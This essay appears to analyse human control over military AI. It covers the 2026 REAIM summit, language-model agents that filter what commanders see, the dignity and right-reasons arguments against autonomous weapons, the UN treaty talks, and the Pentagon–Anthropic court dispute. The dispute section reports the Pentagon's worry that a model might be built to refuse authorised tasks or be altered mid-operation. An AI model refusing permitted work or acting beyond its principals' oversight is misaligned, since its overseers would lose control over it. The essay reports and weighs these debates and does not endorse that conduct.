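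### The REAIM summit of 2026

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 and produced a non-binding document, *Pathways to Action*. The states that endorsed it agree that decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. How closely people need to be involved depends, among other things, on the setting, the task, the risks, and people's training and fatigue. The document recommends that people become familiar with a system before using it in operations. It also recommends testing tied to defined uses, with certification "where appropriate", and records that investigators could use. The endorsing states acknowledge that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

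The A Coruña Declaration drew less support than its predecessors. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, put the total at 40, compared with more than 50 for the 2023 document and more than 60 for the 2024 one. The Spanish government's undated list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. It includes Ukraine but not the United States, Israel, Russia or China. Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing.

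This probably has more to do with politics than with the idea of human judgement. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, and RSIS links the loss of momentum partly to Washington's worsening relations with Beijing and Europe. The document also left out a proposal by REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. In June 2026 the United Nations held its first informal exchanges on military AI, which GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes as the possible start of a more permanent forum.

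### Who chose what the commander sees?

A commander can make a decision carefully and still have little influence over what is decided. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues this with the example of a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor acts in good faith on this evidence and charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission explains why the innocent person was charged.

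Software that sifts intelligence is in the same position as the police officer. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) is mainly about agents built on large language models. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps that lead to a strike. Such an agent makes a plan, carries it out using tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and repeats the process until it has met its goal.

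Suppose a commander types, "Find the launchers that could hit the town tonight." The agent breaks this into smaller tasks and decides which drones to send. If a patrol report conflicts with a radio intercept, it chooses how to interpret them. It may remember that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last week, and so accept a match with a lower confidence score. It also decides when to consult a person, which fixed settings determined in older systems. An agent's developers can write a rule for this too, but the language model may have to interpret it.

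By the time the lorry appears on the commander's screen, the agent has made most of the choices that explain why it is there. Davidovic's minimum for human control, which is meant to be modest, is that someone's judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation for why this target was hit. Approving an agent's selection doesn't meet that minimum, and the judgement of the developers and testers is too remote from the particular strike to meet it. Supervisors couldn't follow the agent's work in real time without another AI to interpret it. Davidovic concludes that armies can't justify using such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

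It is unclear how far armies have gone in this direction. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the defence company Anduril, and there is no public evidence that it is built around a language-model agent. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

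Commanders have always depended on staff to select information for them, because no general could read everything the staff at headquarters read. This is the obvious answer to Davidovic, but those staff were using their own judgement. A general could ask an analyst what had been left out, and could discipline one who had hidden something. When an AI agent does the analysts' work, perhaps nobody has judged what to leave out.

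The objection is weaker when the commander can look at the target independently. A second drone would show the queue at the bakery whether or not the agent had mentioned it, just as a call to the suspect's lawyer would have revealed the alibi. The objection is strongest when the target is a person whom software has linked to an armed group, because staff may be able to check the link only against the data the software used.

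### Control over the advice

One response is to require human control over the advice as well as the weapon. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) starts from the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, which requires that people can tell whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets and can intervene. The paper adds a matching condition for decision-support systems, under which people must be able to check whether what the software has perceived is true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate the consequences of acting on them, and filter out bad advice.

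They propose three measures to make this possible. Designers should build in pauses before the most serious decisions and flag moments when users are likely to rely too heavily on the machine. Armies should specify who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach "reflective skepticism" about the software as well as how to operate it. The authors would prefer a treaty that requires all this, but they doubt that states will agree on one soon and would accept national military manuals instead.

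Checking AI output takes up some of the time that armies hoped to save by using it. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of nuclear early warning. A missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection would leave leaders more of that time to think. But even a very accurate system could raise a false alarm, and the consequences would be so terrible that people would have to verify every warning, which could use up all the time saved. Ordinary targeting often leaves more time for checking. If software finds a weapons store in five minutes instead of five hours, staff can spend an hour checking it and still finish far sooner. When they are short of time, it is often because commanders expect them to keep up with the machine.

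This reply doesn't refute Davidovic. If nobody can check what an agent has chosen to collect and discard, then by Amoroso and colleagues' condition the army lacks meaningful control and shouldn't use the agent for that work. The disagreement is about how many systems would fail this condition. A vision model that draws a box around a lorry could pass, because a person can look at what is in the box and check that it is a lorry.

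### Judging a system nobody can see inside

Wood and Rebera are more hopeful about systems whose workings are hidden even from their developers. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can't see inside a dog's head but learns to notice when it is confused or about to bolt. An operator could likewise learn to tell when a system is reliable and when it is near its limits.

They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander can make only so many sound decisions before becoming tired and overloaded, and needs rest to recover. Commanders should therefore leave opaque software switched off by default, and use it only when they expect to run out of judgement without it and neither subordinates nor more predictable software can take enough of the load. For example, a commander facing an enemy build-up might be able to cope for now but not handle a second front as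 well. She might let software analyse some of the surveillance, or let it run the whole targeting cycle for incoming missiles and drones only. Superiors should withhold such systems from officers who lack the character or experience to make this choice.

The default is sensible and much stricter than current practice with systems like Maven, which staff use routinely. Wood and Rebera are less convincing when they suggest that a commander who has handed over tasks should finish the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the handover was unnecessary. That would leave the commander little reserve for a surprise that night. It also relies on commanders to notice their own exhaustion, which tired people are often bad at.

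The comparison with animal handlers also has problems. A handler finds out within seconds whether the dog was right, but a commander may not learn for months, if at all, that a strike killed civilians. The commander may also not have long enough to get to know a system, because developers may retrain its software within weeks or months, as Wood and Rebera note. Experiments on how operators treat a machine's advice are better evidence of whether training can produce the judgement Wood and Rebera describe.

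The simplest reply is to keep AI out of jobs where people can't supervise it. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, suggest restricting decision-support systems to clearly defined tasks or settings, and perhaps limiting those that keep learning during use. They would exclude such systems from nuclear command. Davidovic considers a ban on agents for intelligence and battle management unrealistic because armies are already adopting them. The fallback is better testing, along with safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Davidovic also wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work, because a signature there is "window dressing" that distracts from other protections. For those uses, the case for tested AI under a commander's judgement would have to rest almost entirely on the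 testing.

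## The case against machines in decisions to kill

Some critics object to a machine deciding that a person should die, however accurate it is. They would still object if testing showed that the system never mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher, and their objection covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, put this argument to governments in 2013 as the UN's expert on unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, supposes that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war and would save lives on average. Would it still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill? The case for saying yes has four steps:

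1. Taking a life is so grave that a person has to decide to do it, thinking it over where there is time and accepting responsibility for the death.
2. A machine can't do this, because it has no morality and no life of its own to lose.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, no person has made a decision about that death.
4. The killing is therefore wrong even if the target was lawful, and no degree of accuracy can make it right.

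Heyns points out that we let machines judge whether a ball was out but not whether a defendant is guilty, and that courts are reluctant to try people in their absence. In a later article, which Renic and Schwarz (2023) quote in *Crimes of Dispassion*, he added that the victim of a machine has no chance, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion in 2012 on legal grounds. Asaro argued that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision before anyone uses lethal force, and that an army can't delegate that decision to an automated process. If it does, Asaro argued, any resulting death is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's conclusion that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" and calls the position "Prohibitionism". Asaro's reading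 of the laws of war is open to doubt, because the people who wrote the treaties assumed that humans would make these decisions when nothing else could, and may not have meant to require it.

The Holy See also opposes such weapons. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged them to work towards a ban. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticised political and military leaders for delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

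### Shells and mines

Soldiers have long killed people they never saw. An artillery crew shelling a wood may know only that an enemy company is somewhere inside. Nobody considers the soldiers individually, and none of them can appeal to the gunners' humanity. If dignity requires a person to weigh each life separately, it rules out most artillery fire and much bombing, a conclusion few critics of autonomous weapons would accept. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

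It might matter how much the person who fires knows. Gunners who shell a wood choose the place and time, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. But this depends on how they use it. Someone who sends a drone to search one street for ten minutes could know more about who will die than the gunners do. The concern about knowledge is therefore a good argument for limiting the area and duration of an attack, but not for banning every autonomous weapon.

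Renic and Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, argue that killing by an autonomous weapon differs from killing by a person in how the victim is selected. They accept that a missile does the same thing to a body whether a drone pilot or a program picked the target. But a vision model processes a person as numbers for the brightness and colour of pixels, and calculates the probability that those numbers belong to a category such as "enemy". Renic and Schwarz think people should be free from attack by systems that can't assess their moral worth. Some defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the weapon decides nothing and only carries out rules that people gave it. Renic and Schwarz reply that developers train these systems as well as program them, and that the systems make many of the calculations without supervision.

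This distinguishes an algorithm from a shell, but it is less clear that it makes the algorithm worse. A shell hits soldiers, farmers and the wounded alike. Software that separates them, however crudely, might seem less of an insult.

Mines are a closer comparison, because the victim sets them off and nobody makes a decision at the time. Heyns counts this among the reasons states banned anti-personnel mines, along with the more familiar reason that they harm civilians indiscriminately. To separate the two reasons, suppose an army fences off and marks the minefield around its base, a case that *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) raises. No civilians wander in, so the mines kill only attacking soldiers. If you still think these deaths are worse than deaths from a sentry's rifle, you probably accept something like the dignity argument. If not, you probably objected to mines because they harm civilians.

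### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser start from how we judge soldiers. A soldier who joined the army because he wanted to kill people of a particular race might shoot only lawful targets and break no rules, but most of us would still think he was doing wrong. We would also be uneasy about a soldier who follows the rules without any sense of why killing is serious, and we wouldn't want an army to recruit such people deliberately.

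They think an autonomous weapon would be like the second soldier. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarises their argument that deploying such a weapon would be wrong even if it made moral decisions as well as people do, because it couldn't make them for the right reasons. They think that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs or desires, and that machines lack these.

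Simpson considers the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that some real soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge, and their commanders can't always tell which ones. If bad motives make a killing worse, there is some reason to prefer a weapon that can't have any to troops who will probably have good motives but might not. This reply works only if killing for no reason is better than killing for a bad one, and the example of the unfeeling soldier is meant to make us doubt that.

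I find it more doubtful that the weapon's reasons are the ones that count.

 

Like an autonomous weapon, a guided missile has no reasons for what it does, and we judge the strike by the reasons of whoever fired it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against troops attacking a town may have good reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that the commander didn't choose which particular people died, but gunners who shell a wood don't choose which particular people they kill either.

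Their argument also has an odd consequence, which they accept. A mine that could recognise children and not explode would in a sense choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. In that respect it would be worse than an ordinary mine, which chooses nothing. They allow that the smarter mine could still be better overall, because it would spare civilians.

### Cold violence

Arkin hopes that robots will behave better than soldiers because they don't feel rage. Renic and Schwarz reply that people have also committed atrocities calmly and systematically. In the Vietnam War, the American military measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to treat almost anyone as the enemy. A conical hat or loose black clothing could make someone a suspect. An American medic, Wayne Smith, called the system "a real incentivizing of death". In the later American drone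 programme, the standard for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama said afterwards that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms.

To explain how this happens, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's reluctance to kill. With authorisation, people set aside their own judgement because someone in authority has approved the killing. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can have the same effect if staff believe it knows better than they do. Routinisation divides the work into small technical tasks, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. With dehumanisation, people see the victims as members of a category. One American intelligence source said that a person tracked by drones was just a "selector" to an analyst, and that staff stopped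 using the person's name.

People, not autonomous weapons, chose the targets in all of these examples, so the history also shows how often human judgement fails to restrain killing. Renic and Schwarz accept this and don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They argue that people can sometimes recognise that a category is too broad and hold back, whereas an autonomous weapon can't. But people also set the weapon's limits and could tighten them, much as Obama tightened the rules for drone strikes.

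Their examples are better evidence against organising killing around broad categories and pressure for numbers than against one type of weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example, doesn't sort people into categories. Their argument does have the advantage that wartime records could test it. If it is right, armies that automate targeting should become less careful about whom they attack.

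### What if the machine kills fewer civilians?

Suppose an army has to take a town. Its soldiers would kill 20 civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill 10. Heyns treats the wrong of letting a machine decide as an "overriding consideration", so on that view the army has to send the soldiers. Ten more civilians would die so that a person could make each decision to kill, and it is hard to see how this respects the civilians' dignity. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any case for a ban has to outweigh the strong moral reasons in favour of the technology.

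Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a weaker claim than Heyns. They think there is always a serious moral reason against letting a machine make decisions to kill, but that this reason could be outweighed if the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Their claim is easier to defend, but it means accepting that test results could matter.

The figures of 10 and 20 are invented, and Heyns puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) questions promises that new weapons will be more precise and humane, because today's most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a fair warning about sales claims but weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, since armies in those wars also used many other weapons.

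Counting civilian deaths also leaves out the enemy soldiers whom a person might have spared. Heyns observes that soldiers sometimes show more compassion than the law requires. A weapon built to meet only the legal minimum would always attack the bathing soldier.

An army may not have to choose between accuracy and human judgement, since software could alert a person, as Lewis and Ilachinski propose. It still has to choose when an attack leaves no time for an alert, or when jamming has cut the link between the weapon and its operator.

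### Does the argument reach software that only advises?

Taken literally, the dignity argument doesn't apply to a decision-support system like Maven, because a person approves each strike. But its first premise requires more than approval. Heyns warned that someone supervising an autonomous weapon may be out of the loop in practice, because the machine works too fast and the supervisor can't access the information behind its decisions. An officer who approves forty targets at two seconds each is in much the same position, and has hardly considered the lives at stake. Spending an hour checking a single target that software suggested would satisfy the argument. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons wouldn't prevent the two-second approvals.

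The right-reasons argument also applies to some advice. An officer can have good reasons for approving a strike on a rocket launcher that is about to fire. But if the officer knows only that software has given a man a high score for links to an armed group, that score is the officer's only reason for killing him. Renic and Schwarz's argument applies most widely, since a headquarters that works through computer-generated lists could show all three of Kelman's processes even if it had no autonomous weapons.

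### A total ban or a narrower one

Asaro wanted to prohibit any system that kills without a human decision. Heyns asked for national moratoria on testing, producing and using autonomous weapons until countries agreed on rules for them. The ICRC wants a treaty with a narrower prohibition, covering autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. The treaty would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use, and the ICRC states that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, also combines prohibitions with restrictions, according to Anews.

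The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that echoes the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and on those whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying troops may be a lawful target while the army uses it, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

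The proposals would affect different systems as follows:

| System | Ban on all autonomous weapons | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles | Forbids it | Allows it within limits |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Forbids it | Allows it within limits |
| Drone that selects and attacks buses it classifies as troop transport | Forbids it | Forbids it |
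| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Software that recommends a person as a target | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

The ICRC's reasons are largely practical. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people wouldn't risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better recognition software might weaken the first reason but wouldn't affect the second. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, also describes machines targeting human beings as a moral line, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report.

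The dignity argument doesn't support drawing the line exactly where the ICRC does, between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target objects. A drone that hunts tanks kills their crews, and nobody has weighed those lives either. The ICRC's line makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter and its status as a lawful target is less likely to change within minutes.

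### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

Before the review conference of November 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. The draft it considered in August would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and would make human judgement and control mandatory for the others. It didn't ban targeting people, and it omitted the December 2025 version's restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both rules but still considered the draft a good enough basis for a treaty.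 Even a binding treaty with that text would lack a ban on targeting people, which is the rule that matters most to people who accept the dignity argument.

In October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly committee resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, and that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the committee, proposed finishing a draft by 2028. At the conference, around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report summarised by Khaama Press.

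The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a commitment to a binding treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and will then recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

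Russia, the United States and Israel did most to hold up an agreement, mainly because they opposed making the future instrument binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that campaigners also blamed Russia and the United States for the weak wording. In earlier rounds, both governments argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. The United States also told the talks in 2018 that autonomy in weapons could help protect civilians, an argument close to Arkin's. The ICRC replies that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions unanswered, including whether a machine may select a person to kill if it otherwise obeys every rule.

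Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. They would probably get stronger rules that way, but the countries most likely to build the weapons could refuse to join. States negotiated the 1997 mine ban outside the Convention, for example, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined it. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently left the ban because of threats from Russia.

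## The case for less human control in fast combat

Most officers and ministers who want to loosen human control argue that in some fights nobody can decide in time, or the link to the weapon has failed, and that a force that insists on human approval will lose its own people. They don't claim that machines judge better than people.

### Seconds to act, and no signal

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. In that time an operator would have to notice the missile, check that it wasn't a friendly aircraft and order a gun to fire, perhaps while more missiles were arriving. Navies therefore use guns such as the Phalanx, which can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, notes that such defences react faster than a human operator, and cites an estimate that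 89 countries use them.

Over land in Ukraine, the usual problem is jamming. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. The link also weakens as the drone drops behind trees or hills, so it often fails just before impact. Terminal guidance is a common solution. The pilot still chooses the target, marking a vehicle on the video while the link works. Software then follows that patch of the picture and steers the drone into the vehicle.

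Other drones can select their own targets. The Saker Scout, made by the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment and can strike what it finds, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Selecting a target is much harder than terminal guidance, which follows a marked vehicle without having to identify it. The software has to distinguish enemy vehicles from friendly ones, and both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks. The pilot may also know that a friendly unit is about to retreat along the same road as the target. These are good reasons to leave the choice to a person even when software flies the last stretch.

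The degree of autonomy that jamming justifies depends on when the drone loses its link to the pilot. If the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, terminal guidance is enough. If jamming covers the whole area, the pilot never sees a target, and the army must either let the drone choose one or find another way to attack. One alternative is a drone controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind it. Jammers can't affect the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

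Jamming is a reason to give drones more autonomy, but it can also cause the kind of mistake that a person might have caught. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering whether jamming had disrupted the drones and they had then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

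### Sparing one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, one of the three who argued that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons, had earlier made a well-known case for drones in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that commanders should not make soldiers risk their lives if a safer method would achieve the same worthwhile goal equally well. For example, he thought it wrong to send a soldier to defuse a bomb if a robot could do it as well. He concluded that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft instead of crewed ones, provided that armies can fight as effectively and as justly with them.

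The head of the Royal Air Force, Harv Smith, made a similar case in November 2026. Smith wants to update the wartime slogan "steel, not flesh" to "autonomy, not flesh", according to Vesti.bg's *Следващият изтребител на Великобритания може да е последният пилотиран самолет на ВВС*, a Bulgarian summary of Smith's Telegraph article. AI doesn't tire, black out in a tight turn or lose concentration after ten hours. But Smith thinks people must remain responsible for military decisions.

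Strawser was writing about drones that people fly, and the argument is weaker for autonomous ones. Remote control already takes the pilot out of the aircraft, so autonomy adds less safety than that first step did. Still, soldiers in a trench are safer if a drone can stop an approaching tank after its link fails, and drone crews near the front are safer if they can transmit less, because transmitting can give away their position. But autonomy also removes a person who might have noticed a mistake.

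Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting drones choose targets in a contested town saves two soldiers a week but kills four more civilians. Strawser's principle doesn't cover this case, because it compares methods that are otherwise equally good. The philosopher Michael Walzer has long argued that soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians. Others think an army owes more to its own troops than to civilians on the other side. The laws of war let commanders consider their soldiers' safety when judging which precautions are feasible, but give no ratio for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians'. In open country with no civilians nearby, this conflict mostly disappears, and the argument for sparing soldiers is strong.

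### The British debate

Since 2022 Britain has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop. But he also wanted Britain to be able to remove that person "when required", because its adversaries wouldn't care about having one. These statements are compatible only if the requirement for a human allows exceptions. The government had begun reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February, and some officials wanted to make human involvement optional.

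Carns said this was consistent with existing policy, and he may well be right. A minister could argue that when jamming is heavy, choosing the drone's search area and types of target is enough human involvement. *Killing By Code*, a briefing from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Dorsey told the Financial Times that taking people out of targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

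In a parliamentary answer reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the defence minister Luke Pollard again promised context-appropriate human involvement. He also gave reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, including lower risk to personnel and the ability to operate where an enemy tries to deny access. Britain still hasn't made clear whether a person must choose each target.

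### America's "AI-first" strategy

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out its plans for AI in three memoranda on 9 January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as an agenda for adopting AI at "wartime speed". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, gave the reason: "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

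Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy also included an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, so this could include use in a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the department's own review.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Congress can partly check this, because the Pentagon must notify it within 30 days of any change to the autonomous-weapons directive and report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute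 over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Anthropic's two limits

The "any lawful use" rule led to a dispute with Anthropic. Defence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

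In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" (Amodei, 2026). But he wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them and that proper guardrails didn't exist. Anthropic had offered to help improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei's objection could lose its force if the systems improved, unlike Heyns's, which rests on dignity.

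The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander under attack could not wait for such a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Amodei replied that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms.

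On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. The formal designations followed in early March, under two different laws. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here".

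Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

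The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The majority said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The limit on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that the company could not currently build it into the model, Courthouse News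 reported.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

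Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits described in the California ruling.

Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are a good idea. One company's contract can't prevent them, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Villar adds in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a contractual limit on these weapons, like a treaty that covers only autonomous weapons, leaves out software that only recommends targets.

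### From missiles to streets

Missile defence is the best example of a job people are too slow to do, but it differs from most attacks on land. Sari (2026) notes that autonomous systems have so far mostly attacked objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. An incoming missile is never a civilian object, and a crew that waits may die. On land, a suspected launcher behind a bakery may be a lorry carrying a drainage pipe, and even a real launcher may threaten nobody for hours.

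The same technology can already serve other purposes. POST describes fixed guns that can automatically aim and fire at approaching people or vehicles, which Israel uses for border defence and South Korea has tested. A response within seconds may matter at a border, but the person approaching may be a civilian, such as a farmer. Supporters of less human control could fairly reply that a swarm of drones attacking a trench leaves soldiers as little time to react as a missile does. That would justify automatic fire at the drones, but not an automated search of the nearest town for their pilots.

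Attackers also create much of their own time pressure. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, a pace widely reported in the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine. This figure assumes that staff take the decisions one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each. A bridge or an arms depot will usually still be there in an hour, although a mobile launcher may leave within minutes of firing.

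The article accepts that armies can't keep their present form of oversight at such speeds, and proposes redesigning it. Software could check each recommended target for legal, ethical and strategic problems, and warn, for instance, that a lawful strike on an enemy commander would wreck secret ceasefire talks. This could help, provided officers don't come to treat the absence of a warning as permission to strike.

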